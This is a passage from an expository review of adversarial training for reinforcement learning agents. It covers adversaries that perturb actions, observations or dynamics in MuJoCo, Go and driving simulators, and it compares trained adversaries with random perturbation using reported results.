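Giving the adversary a reward of −V̂_P works only as well as V̂_P estimates value. Lan and colleagues found that such estimates gave some indication of which states would lead to a fall. When their SAC humanoids took over from other SAC agents, the average estimate was 103 in states where the humanoids went on to fall and 305 in states where they did not. For the hopper, the averages were 337 and 355, a much weaker signal.

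The value estimate can also be high when the policy is about to lose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. An adversary rewarded for lowering KataGo's estimate would have received little reward for moving towards these positions. Wang and colleagues' adversary could find them because it learned from the results of the games.

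*Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports a similar mistake by AlphaZero, another program that learned by playing against itself. Its network predicted a certain win in a position that AlphaZero went on to lose. The paper suggests that the program had seen such boards only at the very start of training and had since forgotten what they led to.

Another option is to search directly for wrong value estimates. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found more than 10,000 positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe that AlphaZero badly misjudged, and its modified training method reduced the average error in them by 55%. Such a search can find dangerous states that look safe, but it may also spend time on states where a wrong estimate does no harm.

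### What practice in those states does

Lan and colleagues also tested the third premise, using a simulator that can restart from any recorded state. Their method stores states from which the agent has collected high rewards over the next 50 steps, which shows that success from them is possible. For some training episodes, it draws five of these states and starts from the one with the lowest current value estimate. This favours states that the agent could once handle but may have forgotten how to.

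The SAC humanoids had fallen in 38.0% of tests that began in other SAC agents' states. Restarting from randomly chosen stored states reduced this to 19.7%, and choosing the lowest-valued of five reduced it to 5.8%. With this method, the average return in ordinary tests rose slightly, from 5,650 to 5,899, for the same number of training steps. The method uses no adversary, but the result supports the central idea that practice helps more when it concentrates on states with a low current value.

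For robots that handle objects, the gains have been smaller. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,184 human demonstrations of how to recover from failed attempts and added them to the training data of two policies. On four sets of recovery tests, success rates rose by between 0.1 and 7.3 percentage points, but none exceeded 34%, so most recovery attempts still failed. Success on ordinary tests changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.2.

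#### Learning from states in which the agent earns nothing

The agent may learn nothing from difficult states if it never earns a reward in them, because RL then has no successes to reinforce. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* reports that a protagonist earned no reward when the adversary joined too early, so in its training schedule the protagonist first trains alone.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, deal with the same problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Before the game begins, their attack adds up to three objects to the kitchen, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Playing out every possible arrangement would take too long, so the attack estimates which objects would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. It therefore aims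 to disrupt the agent's behaviour rather than search directly for low-value states. The attack reduced the agents' scores almost to zero in some layouts.

Wang and Liu's defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), begins with supervised learning. Using recorded games, they train the agent to act in a disturbed kitchen much as it would have acted in the standard one. Most of its old skills still apply, since an onion on a counter rarely blocks the work. They soften the target probabilities so that the agent does not learn to ignore the objects altogether. The agent can then earn at least some rewards, and they switch to ordinary RL, starting games from the standard kitchen, five arrangements chosen by the attack and five random ones.

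The table shows averages over six kitchen layouts, calculated from the scores that Wang and Liu report. The first and last rows are for agents originally trained by self-play, with one policy controlling both cooks.

| Training | Standard kitchen | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training in the standard kitchen | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Varied starts without the supervised stage | 368 | 193 | 129 |
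| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

BAT raised the score in every column, including the one for the standard kitchen. But varied starts without the supervised stage provided about three-quarters of the improvement under attack and did better than BAT in two of the six layouts, so the supervised stage helped on average but was not essential. The experiment does not show how much the attack's choice of objects mattered, because both methods trained on the same mixture of random and attack-chosen starts. Measuring this would require a group trained on random starts alone.

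#### When practice spoils ordinary behaviour

The main evidence against the third premise comes from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). The adversary in this paper changes what the protagonist observes at each step, without moving its body. Training against it lowered the return in undisturbed tests by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. But the policies did much better under the worst attack, where the return on Hopper rose from 79 to 1,001.

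In the setting Li and colleagues study, the adversary may make only changes that leave the optimal action the same, so in theory the best policy is the same with and without the adversary. They attribute the loss to the learning process. The strongest adversary creates many local optima, which are robust but mediocre policies that no small change can improve, and training gets stuck at one of them.

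An adversary that pushes the body may not have the same effect, and the RARL results of Pinto and colleagues showed no such loss. Lan and colleagues' method and BAT both keep some ordinary starts and do not disturb the agent after a difficult start. The adversary in these MuJoCo tests, however, interferes throughout the episode, which probably makes it harder for the protagonist to learn what works in normal conditions.

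Starting a small share of training games from difficult positions can change a policy's behaviour. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate gradually fell, reaching 0 out of 50 games against one later version, but Wang and colleagues could retrain the adversary to win again.

### Whether deployment produces the same states

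An adversary that acts through the simulator's physics can reach only states that are possible there, whereas a researcher's list of difficult starting states may include impossible ones. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a recovery controller, which takes over when the learning policy is about to fall, from random postures meant to imitate that policy's failures. In one case, the random postures always had the robot facing up, although the learning policy could also leave it face down. For a two-legged walker, the controller's training score did not predict how well it worked in use, and testing it on states the learning policy had reached was a better guide.

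Still, a possible state may be very unlikely. An adversary can combine several pushes, each timed to do the most harm, to force a robot into a posture it might not otherwise reach in years of use. Practising in that posture would then have little benefit and could take time away from more common problems.

Uesato and colleagues avoid this by letting their adversary choose only among starting conditions drawn from the distribution expected in use. They know how much more often the adversary picks each condition than it would occur by chance, so they can correct for this and estimate the true failure rate. The method requires a known distribution, which a robot's designers often lack. Wang and Liu use a looser restriction that requires only that the objects could have ended up there in ordinary play.

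Laux and colleagues' results on the robot arm suggest that how far the adversary moves the arm also matters. Protagonists averaged 36% success in tests after training with an adversary that moved the arm for one step before they took over, compared with 30% for five steps and 26% for twenty. The differences are small relative to the errors, but Laux and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The test positions were close to the training positions, so a single step was enough to create a useful new start. A longer sequence could reach more varied states, but it also took the adversary through positions where the objects were already apart.

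An adversary that only moves the agent cannot expose it to every state. In their work on generalisation, Witty and colleagues distinguish states that the agent's own policy visits, states that only a different policy would visit, and states that no policy could reach in the training environment. Such an adversary can add states of the second kind to the agent's training, but not the third. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of new combinations of objects. If the training environment never produces a combination, neither more exploration nor more data from that environment will include it. To prepare a policy for such states, the adversary must be able to change the environment itself.

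## What the adversary is allowed to change

At each step of an episode, an adversary can falsify what the protagonist observes, tamper with the protagonist's chosen action, or change what happens next. Some of these disturbances change the protagonist's state, while others only mislead it about the state it is in. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish five points of interference. The table illustrates them with a self-driving car.

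| What the adversary alters | Example | Does this put the car in a different state? |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | A sensor reports the wrong distance to another car | Only if the policy acts differently as a result |
| The action | The wheels turn a few degrees further than the policy chose | Yes |
| The state, just before the action takes effect | Nearby cars shift after the policy has decided to change lanes | Yes |
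| The transition | Nearby cars change speed during the lane change | Yes |
| The state, just after the transition | Nearby cars shift before the policy's next decision | Yes |

Observations and actions are lists of numbers that pass between the policy and the simulator, so researchers can alter them in any environment. The other three kinds of interference require changes to the simulator.

### Interfering with actions

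Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two kinds of action interference. Each has a strength α between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the α of CVaR. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α:

$$a_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\nu(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

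In the noisy version, the body carries out a mixture of the two actions at every step:

$$a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b, \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad b \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Suppose α = 0.1, the protagonist pushes the cart right with full force (+1), and the adversary pushes left with full force (−1). In the probabilistic version, the cart receives +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, it receives +0.8 every time. The average push is the same, but the protagonist has to cope with rare jolts in the probabilistic version and a steady loss of force in the noisy one.

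Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden shove and the noisy version to a constant force, such as unexpected extra weight. The shoves are usually very short. With α = 0.1, the adversary has a one in 100,000 chance of controlling any given five steps in a row, so the probabilistic version is a poor model of a motor that has failed permanently.

The pendulum from Morimoto and Doya's experiment shows how much extra weight the adversary can imitate in the noisy version. A 3 kg weight moves as a 1 kg weight would if two-thirds of the motor's torque were cancelled. An adversary that always chooses b = −a leaves a torque of (1 − 2α)a, so it needs α = 1/3 to cancel that much. With α = 0.1, it can cancel only a fifth of the motor's full torque, which is equivalent to increasing the weight from 1 kg to 1.25 kg.

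#### What the theory guarantees

In a zero-sum game, the protagonist may have to act at random to avoid being predictable. The probabilistic version is an exception, because only one player's action takes effect at each step. The equilibrium value of a state splits into two separate parts:

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') \mid s, a\,] + \alpha \min_b \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') \mid s, b\,]$$

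Neither player's best action depends on what the other chooses in the same step, so a deterministic policy can be optimal.

In the noisy version, a deterministic policy is not always best for the protagonist. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a task with a single state, where the reward is the square of the action carried out and actions range from −1 to 1. If the protagonist always chooses 1 and α = 0.1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If the protagonist chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the sign of the protagonist's action, so its best choice is 0 and the reward is 0.9² = 0.81.

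The probabilistic version also has a training procedure that provably converges. In each round, the protagonist learns its best response to the current adversary. The adversary then moves a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful action under the current values. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the error shrinks by at least 1% per round.

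The proof assumes finitely many states and exact calculations. In the noisy version, updating the adversary correctly would require solving a small game in every state. Tessler and colleagues use the simpler procedure for both versions when they train neural networks, and describe it as a heuristic.

#### What happened in the experiments

The experiments used DDPG, an RL algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions. The first experiments compared many settings on the hopper. Each setting was used to train five policies, which were then tested without an adversary on body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes to its settings could alter the results drastically.

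Tessler and colleagues then fixed α at 0.1 and trained policies for other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. On most of these tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance. The main exception was the pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. They suggest that the settings chosen for the hopper did not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the protagonist to learn to balance.

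Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the protagonist needs to encounter interference while collecting experience. They let it act undisturbed and included the adversary only in the calculations that update the policy. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version also needed interference while collecting experience. This fits the argument for practice in low-value states, because a sudden wrong action can lead to states the protagonist would otherwise rarely visit, whereas a slightly weaker push probably leaves it in fairly familiar ones.

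### Interfering with observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Here the adversary ν replaces the true state with a false one, ŝ, from a permitted set B(s) of similar states:

$$\hat s_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

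The policy acts on the false state, but the physics continues from the true one. Suppose the adversary can shift the reported angle of the pole by up to 2 degrees. When the pole leans 1 degree to the right, the adversary can report a lean of 1 degree to the left. The policy then drives the cart left, which tips the pole further to the right. Once the lean exceeds 2 degrees, the adversary can no longer hide its direction, but by then the pole is falling faster.

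This adversary can only trigger actions that the policy would take in some similar state. If the policy acts in the same way throughout B(s), a false report does no harm. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of value:

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; C \,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here Ṽ is the value under the worst adversary, and D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions assign to the same set of actions. The constant C is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, while no return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D_TV is below about 0.005. It is more useful as a reason to make policies smooth than as a guarantee for a particular policy.

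The resulting method, SA-PPO, modifies PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, by penalizing the policy for acting differently on similar observations. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the more obvious approach of attacking the observations during training. On the hopper, ordinary PPO scored 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the worst of five attacks. Training with attacks on half the steps lowered these scores to 174 and 42. One version of SA-PPO scored 3,523 and 1,403. On the humanoid, the same version raised the score under attack from 884 to 6,074.

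The attack used in training may have been part of the problem. It searched for the false state ŝ with the lowest estimated value V(ŝ), but the protagonist is not in ŝ. A false report is damaging if it makes the protagonist choose a bad action for its true state, and reporting a low-value state may not cause this.

#### Training a second policy to choose the false observations

A smooth policy, one that acts similarly on similar observations, can still follow a bad plan. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) give the example of crossing a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge may be the better choice in fog, but a penalty that encourages smoothness does not teach the agent to prefer it. To learn that, the agent has to account for the consequences of its mistakes.

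In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to choose the false observations that the protagonist receives. The adversary sees the true state, can shift each number in the observation by a limited amount, and is rewarded with the negative of the protagonist's reward. This attack was much stronger than earlier ones. An ordinary PPO policy for the four-legged Ant scored 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the learned one, which made it run backwards. Their defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the protagonist and adversary in turn, as RARL does.

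RARL's protagonist sees the true state, so a frozen adversary is part of an ordinary environment. In ATLA, however, the adversary falsifies observations, so the same observation can come from several true states that call for different actions. The protagonist's task is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions. For example, an agent that remembers being next to a wall one step ago can tell that an observation placing it in the middle of the room is false. Zhang and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that, without memory, there may be no policy that is best from every state.

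One example is a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring square in place of the agent's true position. A policy that was optimal without interference repeatedly led the agent into a trap. A controller with eight memory states, computed for this adversary, achieved an almost perfect score.

For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the protagonist an LSTM, a neural network with memory. They trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table shows average scores under the most damaging of six types of attack.

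| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone hardly helped PPO, but it improved ATLA on all four tasks. Without memory, ATLA did worse than SA-PPO on every task. Combining the learned adversary, memory and the smoothness penalty worked best on every task, though its lead on Walker2d was negligible. The penalty mattered most on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper. A learned adversary has to search a much larger space there, while the penalty directly limits how strongly the policy reacts to changes in its observation.

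In undisturbed tests on Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, the combined method scored between 6% and 14% lower than ordinary PPO. Li, Lv and colleagues found a much larger loss, 32–72%, after adversarial training on observations.

#### Avoiding the second training process

Alternating training needs separate episodes for the adversary, which roughly doubles the number of steps. It is also hard to combine with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which need fewer steps because they reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. ATLA's adversary has to learn from episodes against the current protagonist, so old experience is poorly suited to training it.

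Nakanishi and colleagues' method, virtual alternative training (VALT), derives the adversary from the protagonist's own value estimates. This is possible because the game is zero-sum. For a given protagonist policy, the value of a state to the worst adversary is minus its value to the protagonist under attack, so one set of estimates serves both. Leaving aside a term that encourages exploration, VALT rates a false observation ŝ in the true state s by

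$$V(s, \hat s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\,[\,Q(s, a)\,]$$

The adversary rates a false observation ŝ by the return that the protagonist can expect if it is really in s but acts as if it were in ŝ. This avoids the mistake of rating ŝ by the value of ŝ itself. One version, VALT-SOFT, draws false observations at random but makes the more damaging ones more likely. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes uniformly random observations with the most damaging one that a gradient search can find.

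The next table shows each method's lowest average score over a wider set of attacks than in the ATLA tests.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.5–3 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 | −51 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 0.5–3 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 | 2,026 |
| SAC with an alternating adversary | 5.5–13 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 | 1,823 |
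| ATLA | 10–20 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 | 3,504 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5–3 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 | 4,647 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5–3 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 | 3,584 |

The fairest comparison is with the alternating adversary for SAC, since it uses the same base algorithm. With less than a quarter of the training steps, VALT-SOFT did much better on three tasks and slightly worse on the hopper. Some of VALT's advantage over ATLA comes from SAC itself, which was already robust on the hopper. The smoothness penalty alone did slightly better than VALT on Walker2d, and PPO with a similar penalty did better on Ant, scoring 3,196, although it took 10 million steps.

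VALT still requires choosing how much the adversary interferes with the protagonist. When VALT-SOFT falsified every observation during data collection on Ant, training broke down, which Nakanishi and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. Falsifying half of the observations generally worked well.

### Changing the environment itself

An adversary with access to the simulator can change the state or the transition directly. RARL's adversary, for example, alters the transition by applying forces to parts of the body. The timing of a change affects how the protagonist can respond. If the adversary moves nearby cars after the protagonist has decided to change lanes, that decision was based on their old positions. If it moves them after the lane change, the protagonist sees their new positions before it has to act again.

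A change in mass or friction also alters transitions, but usually lasts for the whole episode. The standard model, the robust Markov decision process, applies the max-min objective to a set of transition functions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* that this problem is NP-hard for general sets, so no efficient method is known. Many algorithms therefore assume that the adversary can choose a different transition for every state and action independently. For example, a robot's torso could be heavy whenever it leans left and light whenever it leans right. Protecting against such physically impossible cases can make a policy too cautious. Xu and colleagues describe sets that reduce this problem by linking the transitions in different states.

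### What each kind of interference can represent

An adversary that falsifies observations can represent faulty or noisy sensors, but it can lead only to states that follow from an action the policy would take in some similar state. An adversary that alters actions can represent weak or unreliable motors. It allows a wider range of next states, including ones that follow from actions the policy would never choose, though the protagonist can see where it has ended up and correct its course. Neither adversary can produce a state that the body's motors could not reach. As Schott and colleagues point out, this limits the changes in physics that altered actions can imitate.

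The pendulum is an especially favourable case because its motor acts on its only joint and can imitate extra weight or friction there. Even so, the noisy version cannot fully imitate a lighter weight. At full torque, a lighter weight would accelerate faster than the motor can accelerate the original one, and no mixture of two permitted torques exceeds the motor's maximum.

In the cart-and-pole task, the motor pushes only the cart. A longer pole responds differently to the same movement of the cart, and no change to the push can reproduce the new motion of both the cart and the pole. Similarly, when a hopper is in the air, its joints cannot change the path of its centre of mass, but a gust of wind can. On ice, its foot slides under forces that ordinary ground would resist.

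Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover every worst case. As with RARL's pushes on the hopper's foot, the guarantee does not strictly apply to their own tests with altered body masses. The improvement in those tests is evidence that robustness can extend beyond the disturbances an adversary can imitate.

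## A trained adversary compared with random perturbation

A simpler way to disturb a policy is to use random perturbations, such as a push of random size and direction or a random error in the reported angle of the pole. These are drawn without regard to their effect on the protagonist. They need no second network and no alternation between two learners, so an adversary is worth adding only if it achieves something that random perturbation does not.

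Researchers use random perturbation both to train policies and to test them. *RANDPOL* (2025), for example, trains a four-legged robot with random pushes. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) tests a walking four-legged robot with 2,000 random shoves, which change its horizontal velocity by up to 3 m/s along each axis, and measures how often the robot stays on its feet.

The disturbance used in training can differ from the one used in testing. A full comparison therefore needs policies trained with random pushes and policies trained against an adversary, with each tested under random pushes, against a trained adversary, and without any disturbance. The RARL experiments of 2017 did not include policies trained with random pushes.

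### Why random pushes tend to cancel out

Suppose each push moves a system one unit to the left or right along a line, and the system stays wherever the pushes leave it. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the pushes, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. After n pushes the displacement x is their sum, and its mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[d_i^2] + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{E}[d_i d_j] = n + 0$$

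The second sum is zero because pushes at different steps are independent, so they point in the same direction as often as in opposite directions. The root mean square displacement is therefore √n. After 100 random pushes, the system is typically about 10 units from where it started, whereas an adversary that pushes in the same direction every time moves it 100 units.

The difference is even larger if the robot falls over only when it is at least 50 units off. The probability that 100 random pushes leave it that far off is about one in 1.8 million, so training in episodes of 100 random pushes would hardly ever include such a state.

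The adversary's advantage over random perturbation is greatest when the system recovers slowly, and it shrinks if the protagonist corrects its position as it goes. If the protagonist undoes a tenth of the displacement at every step, constant pushing in one direction holds the system about 10 units away, while random pushes keep it about 2.3 units away. The ratio then falls from ten to a little over four.

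A random disturbance can also push steadily in one direction. If its direction is chosen at random once and then kept for all 100 steps, the system also moves 100 units. Domain randomisation has this kind of persistence, since a randomly chosen mass or friction usually stays the same for a whole episode. But such a disturbance does not respond to the state, so it cannot change direction when the pole starts to fall the other way or wait until the hopper is in the air. When an experiment compares an adversary with noise drawn independently at each step, the adversary can both keep pushing in one direction and respond to the state, and the result does not show which of these advantages mattered.

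In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) partly separated these effects by adding disturbances to the actions of trained policies, always within the same limit. The table shows the average returns of policies trained without disturbances using TD3, an RL algorithm for continuous actions.

| Disturbance of the actions in the test | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
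|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,548 | 9,745 | 3,155 | 3,953 |
| Random size and direction | 5,447 | 8,985 | 2,145 | 3,925 |
| Full size, random direction | 4,656 | 7,661 | 2,134 | 3,581 |
| Most harmful if no others follow | 3,435 | 5,984 | 1,110 | 1,938 |
| Most harmful if others follow | 719 | 2,941 | 621 | 740 |

Both kinds of chosen disturbance come from value estimates. One set of estimates assumes the policy will act undisturbed from the next step onward, while the other assumes the attack will continue, so a disturbance can be chosen because it makes later ones more effective.

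On Ant, increasing the random disturbances to full size lowered the return by about 800. Choosing the most harmful disturbance for each step lowered it by a further 1,200, and planning for a continued attack lowered it by another 2,700. Planning also made the largest difference on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper and Walker2d, choosing the most harmful disturbance for each step lowered the return more than planning did. On all four tasks, the size of the disturbances mattered much less than how the attacker chose them.

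### When chance is the better model

Gusts of wind and sensor errors do not depend on what would harm the robot most. *Robust Gymnasium* justifies its random disturbances by saying that noise is everywhere in sensors and mechanical hardware. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says that random noise can be generated without knowledge of the policy, so it tests general robustness rather than resistance to one attacker.

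A random test also estimates the average return in use, which a test against a trained adversary cannot do. Suppose policy A earns 900 under random pushes and 300 against the strongest adversary, while policy B earns 800 and 600. If the pushes in deployment resemble those in the random test, policy A will earn more. Policy B is the better choice if somebody may try to topple the robot, or if a single bad episode would do so much damage that the average hardly matters.

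This use of a random test depends on drawing the disturbances from the right distribution. Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, point out that disturbances on a space mission are often correlated in time and space, while random training usually draws them independently. A misaligned engine, for instance, pushes a lander the same way throughout its descent. Engineers who know about such patterns can include them in the random disturbances. An adversary can find harmful patterns that nobody specified, but it may also find some that would never occur.

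### Noise and chosen disturbances in Pong

Early evidence on this comparison came from attacks on a policy's observations. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, trained a policy to play Pong from 42-by-42-pixel images. They altered the images with either random noise or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would move the policy away from its preferred action, then changes every pixel in that direction by the same small amount.

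Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, but noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced the score. FGSM attacks succeeded with changes of only 0.001. As with the pushes, random changes are less effective because they cancel out, here across pixels instead of across time. If all 1,764 pixels had equal influence on the policy, changes in the harmful direction would add up to 1,764 units, compared with about 42 for random changes of the same size.

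Kos and Song also varied the timing of the attack. Disturbing only every tenth frame did not work well. But calculating a disturbance every tenth frame and leaving it in place for the frames in between was as effective as calculating a new one for each frame.

Another version of the attack altered only the frames in which the policy's value estimate was above a threshold, which tends to happen when the player is about to score. It altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more harm than altering about 125 frames at regular intervals. An attacker that can act only occasionally may therefore do best to act in high-value states, where the player has the most expected reward to lose.

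Further training on images disturbed by either random noise or FGSM made the player more resistant to FGSM, though FGSM training may have worked better. The random noise used in training, up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, was at least five times as large as the test attacks, which changed each pixel by 0.001 to 0.01. Training on random noise can therefore give some protection against adversarial disturbances if the noise is large enough to compensate for being undirected. These results are preliminary and come from one game. FGSM also uses only the current frame, so it is a weaker opponent than an adversary that has learned to plan.

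### A driving experiment with a trained adversary

Pan, Seita and colleagues made a fuller comparison in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using the racing simulator TORCS. The policy receives the four most recent camera images and chooses among nine actions, which combine steering left, right or straight ahead with accelerating, braking or neither. It gets a small reward for speed along the road, reduced if the car strays from the centre, and a reward of −2.5 for a catastrophe, meaning that the car is damaged or stuck.

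For the first 550,000 steps, the protagonist drives alone. From then on, the adversary takes full control of the car for one step after every ten protagonist steps. It has the same nine actions and, as in RARL, the opposite reward. The two never act at the same time, so each treats the other's turn as something that happens between its own steps and includes the rewards from that turn in its value estimates. The protagonist therefore learns how much the adversary's next step is likely to reduce its reward.

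Interfering on one step in eleven is a small disturbance, because the protagonist has ten steps to correct the car before the next interference. Pan and colleagues show a trained adversary forcing an ordinary driving policy into a wall by steering persistently to the right, while random actions push the car much less far off course. Three of the nine actions steer right, so the chance that ten random interventions in a row all do so is about one in 59,000.

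#### How the method uses uncertainty

Both drivers also take uncertainty into account. Each has ten estimates of the return that follows an action. The ten share the layers that process the images but have separate output layers, and learn from different random samples of the driver's experience. They tend to agree about familiar situations and to disagree about situations with little data. The disagreement is the variance of the ten estimates around their mean Q̄:

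$$\text{Var}[Q(s,a)] = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \big(Q^i(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

When choosing actions during training, the protagonist subtracts this variance from the estimated return and the adversary adds it:

$$\hat Q_P(s,a) = Q_P(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Var}[Q_P(s,a)]$$

$$\hat Q_A(s,a) = Q_A(s,a) + \lambda\,\text{Var}[Q_A(s,a)]$$

The constant λ is 0.1. Suppose the protagonist estimates a return of 2.0 for overtaking, with a variance of 9, and 1.5 for staying behind, with a variance of 1. It subtracts λ times the variance from each estimate, which gives 1.1 for overtaking and 1.4 for staying behind, so it stays behind. An adversary with the same variances would add 0.9 to its estimate for overtaking and only 0.1 to its estimate for staying behind.

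This adversary has an incentive to seek unfamiliar states, so it can take the protagonist to states where neither agent can predict what will happen. An ordinary adversary has no such incentive, as the example of the three pushes showed.

Pan and colleagues call the variance a measure of risk, but it differs from the risk that CVaR measures. If an action caused a crash half the time, ten well-trained estimates would agree on its average return, and the variance would be close to zero. The variance term therefore discourages the protagonist from actions whose average return is uncertain, rather than actions whose returns are known to vary widely. The term affects only training, and in the tests the protagonist uses the mean of its ten estimates.

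#### What the tests found

Pan and colleagues trained six kinds of policy and tested each one without disturbance, with a random action after every ten of the policy's own, and with a trained adversary choosing that extra action. Policies trained with random perturbation received random actions on the same schedule as the adversary's. The scores below are the average catastrophe reward per episode, so a score closer to zero is better. If each crash counts once, −2.0 means four crashes in every five episodes, and −0.1 means one crash in every 25 episodes.

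| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate, no disturbance | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten estimates, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten estimates, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten estimates, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten estimates, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten estimates, adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

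Some of the robustness came from replacing the single estimate with ten, which improved the score under random actions from −3.0 to −1.1 without any disturbances in training. Adding random actions to the training then barely changed that score, but it improved the score for undisturbed driving from −0.90 to −0.10.

The fairest test of the adversary's contribution compares the two groups with ten estimates, disturbed training and no risk term. The policy trained against the adversary did better under attack, scoring −1.0 against −2.1 for the policy trained with random actions. It also did better under random actions, scoring −0.5 against −1.0, even though the other policy had trained under that kind of disturbance. But it had more catastrophes without any disturbance, scoring −0.30 against −0.10.

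Adding the risk term to random training improved the score under random actions from −1.0 to −0.4, slightly better than adversarial training without the term. Under attack, the score rose only from −2.1 to −2.0. Caution about unfamiliar actions seems to have been enough to handle occasional random errors, but not a driver deliberately steering for the wall.

The full method, which combines an adversary with the risk term, did best in every test, scoring −0.08, −0.1 and −0.1. Under attack, the adversary alone scored −1.0 and the risk term alone −2.0, so the large advantage there appeared only with both parts. However, adding the risk term to adversarial training makes the protagonist cautious and also makes the adversary seek uncertain states. Finding out which change made the difference would require training a cautious protagonist against an ordinary adversary.

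The experiment used a single track, and the table has no error bars. The difference between −0.4 and −0.5 may therefore be due to chance, and even the difference between −0.10 and −0.30 is uncertain. The change from −2.0 to −0.1 under attack is harder to explain by chance, but the adversary-trained policies may have had an advantage in this test if the attacker resembled the one they trained against.

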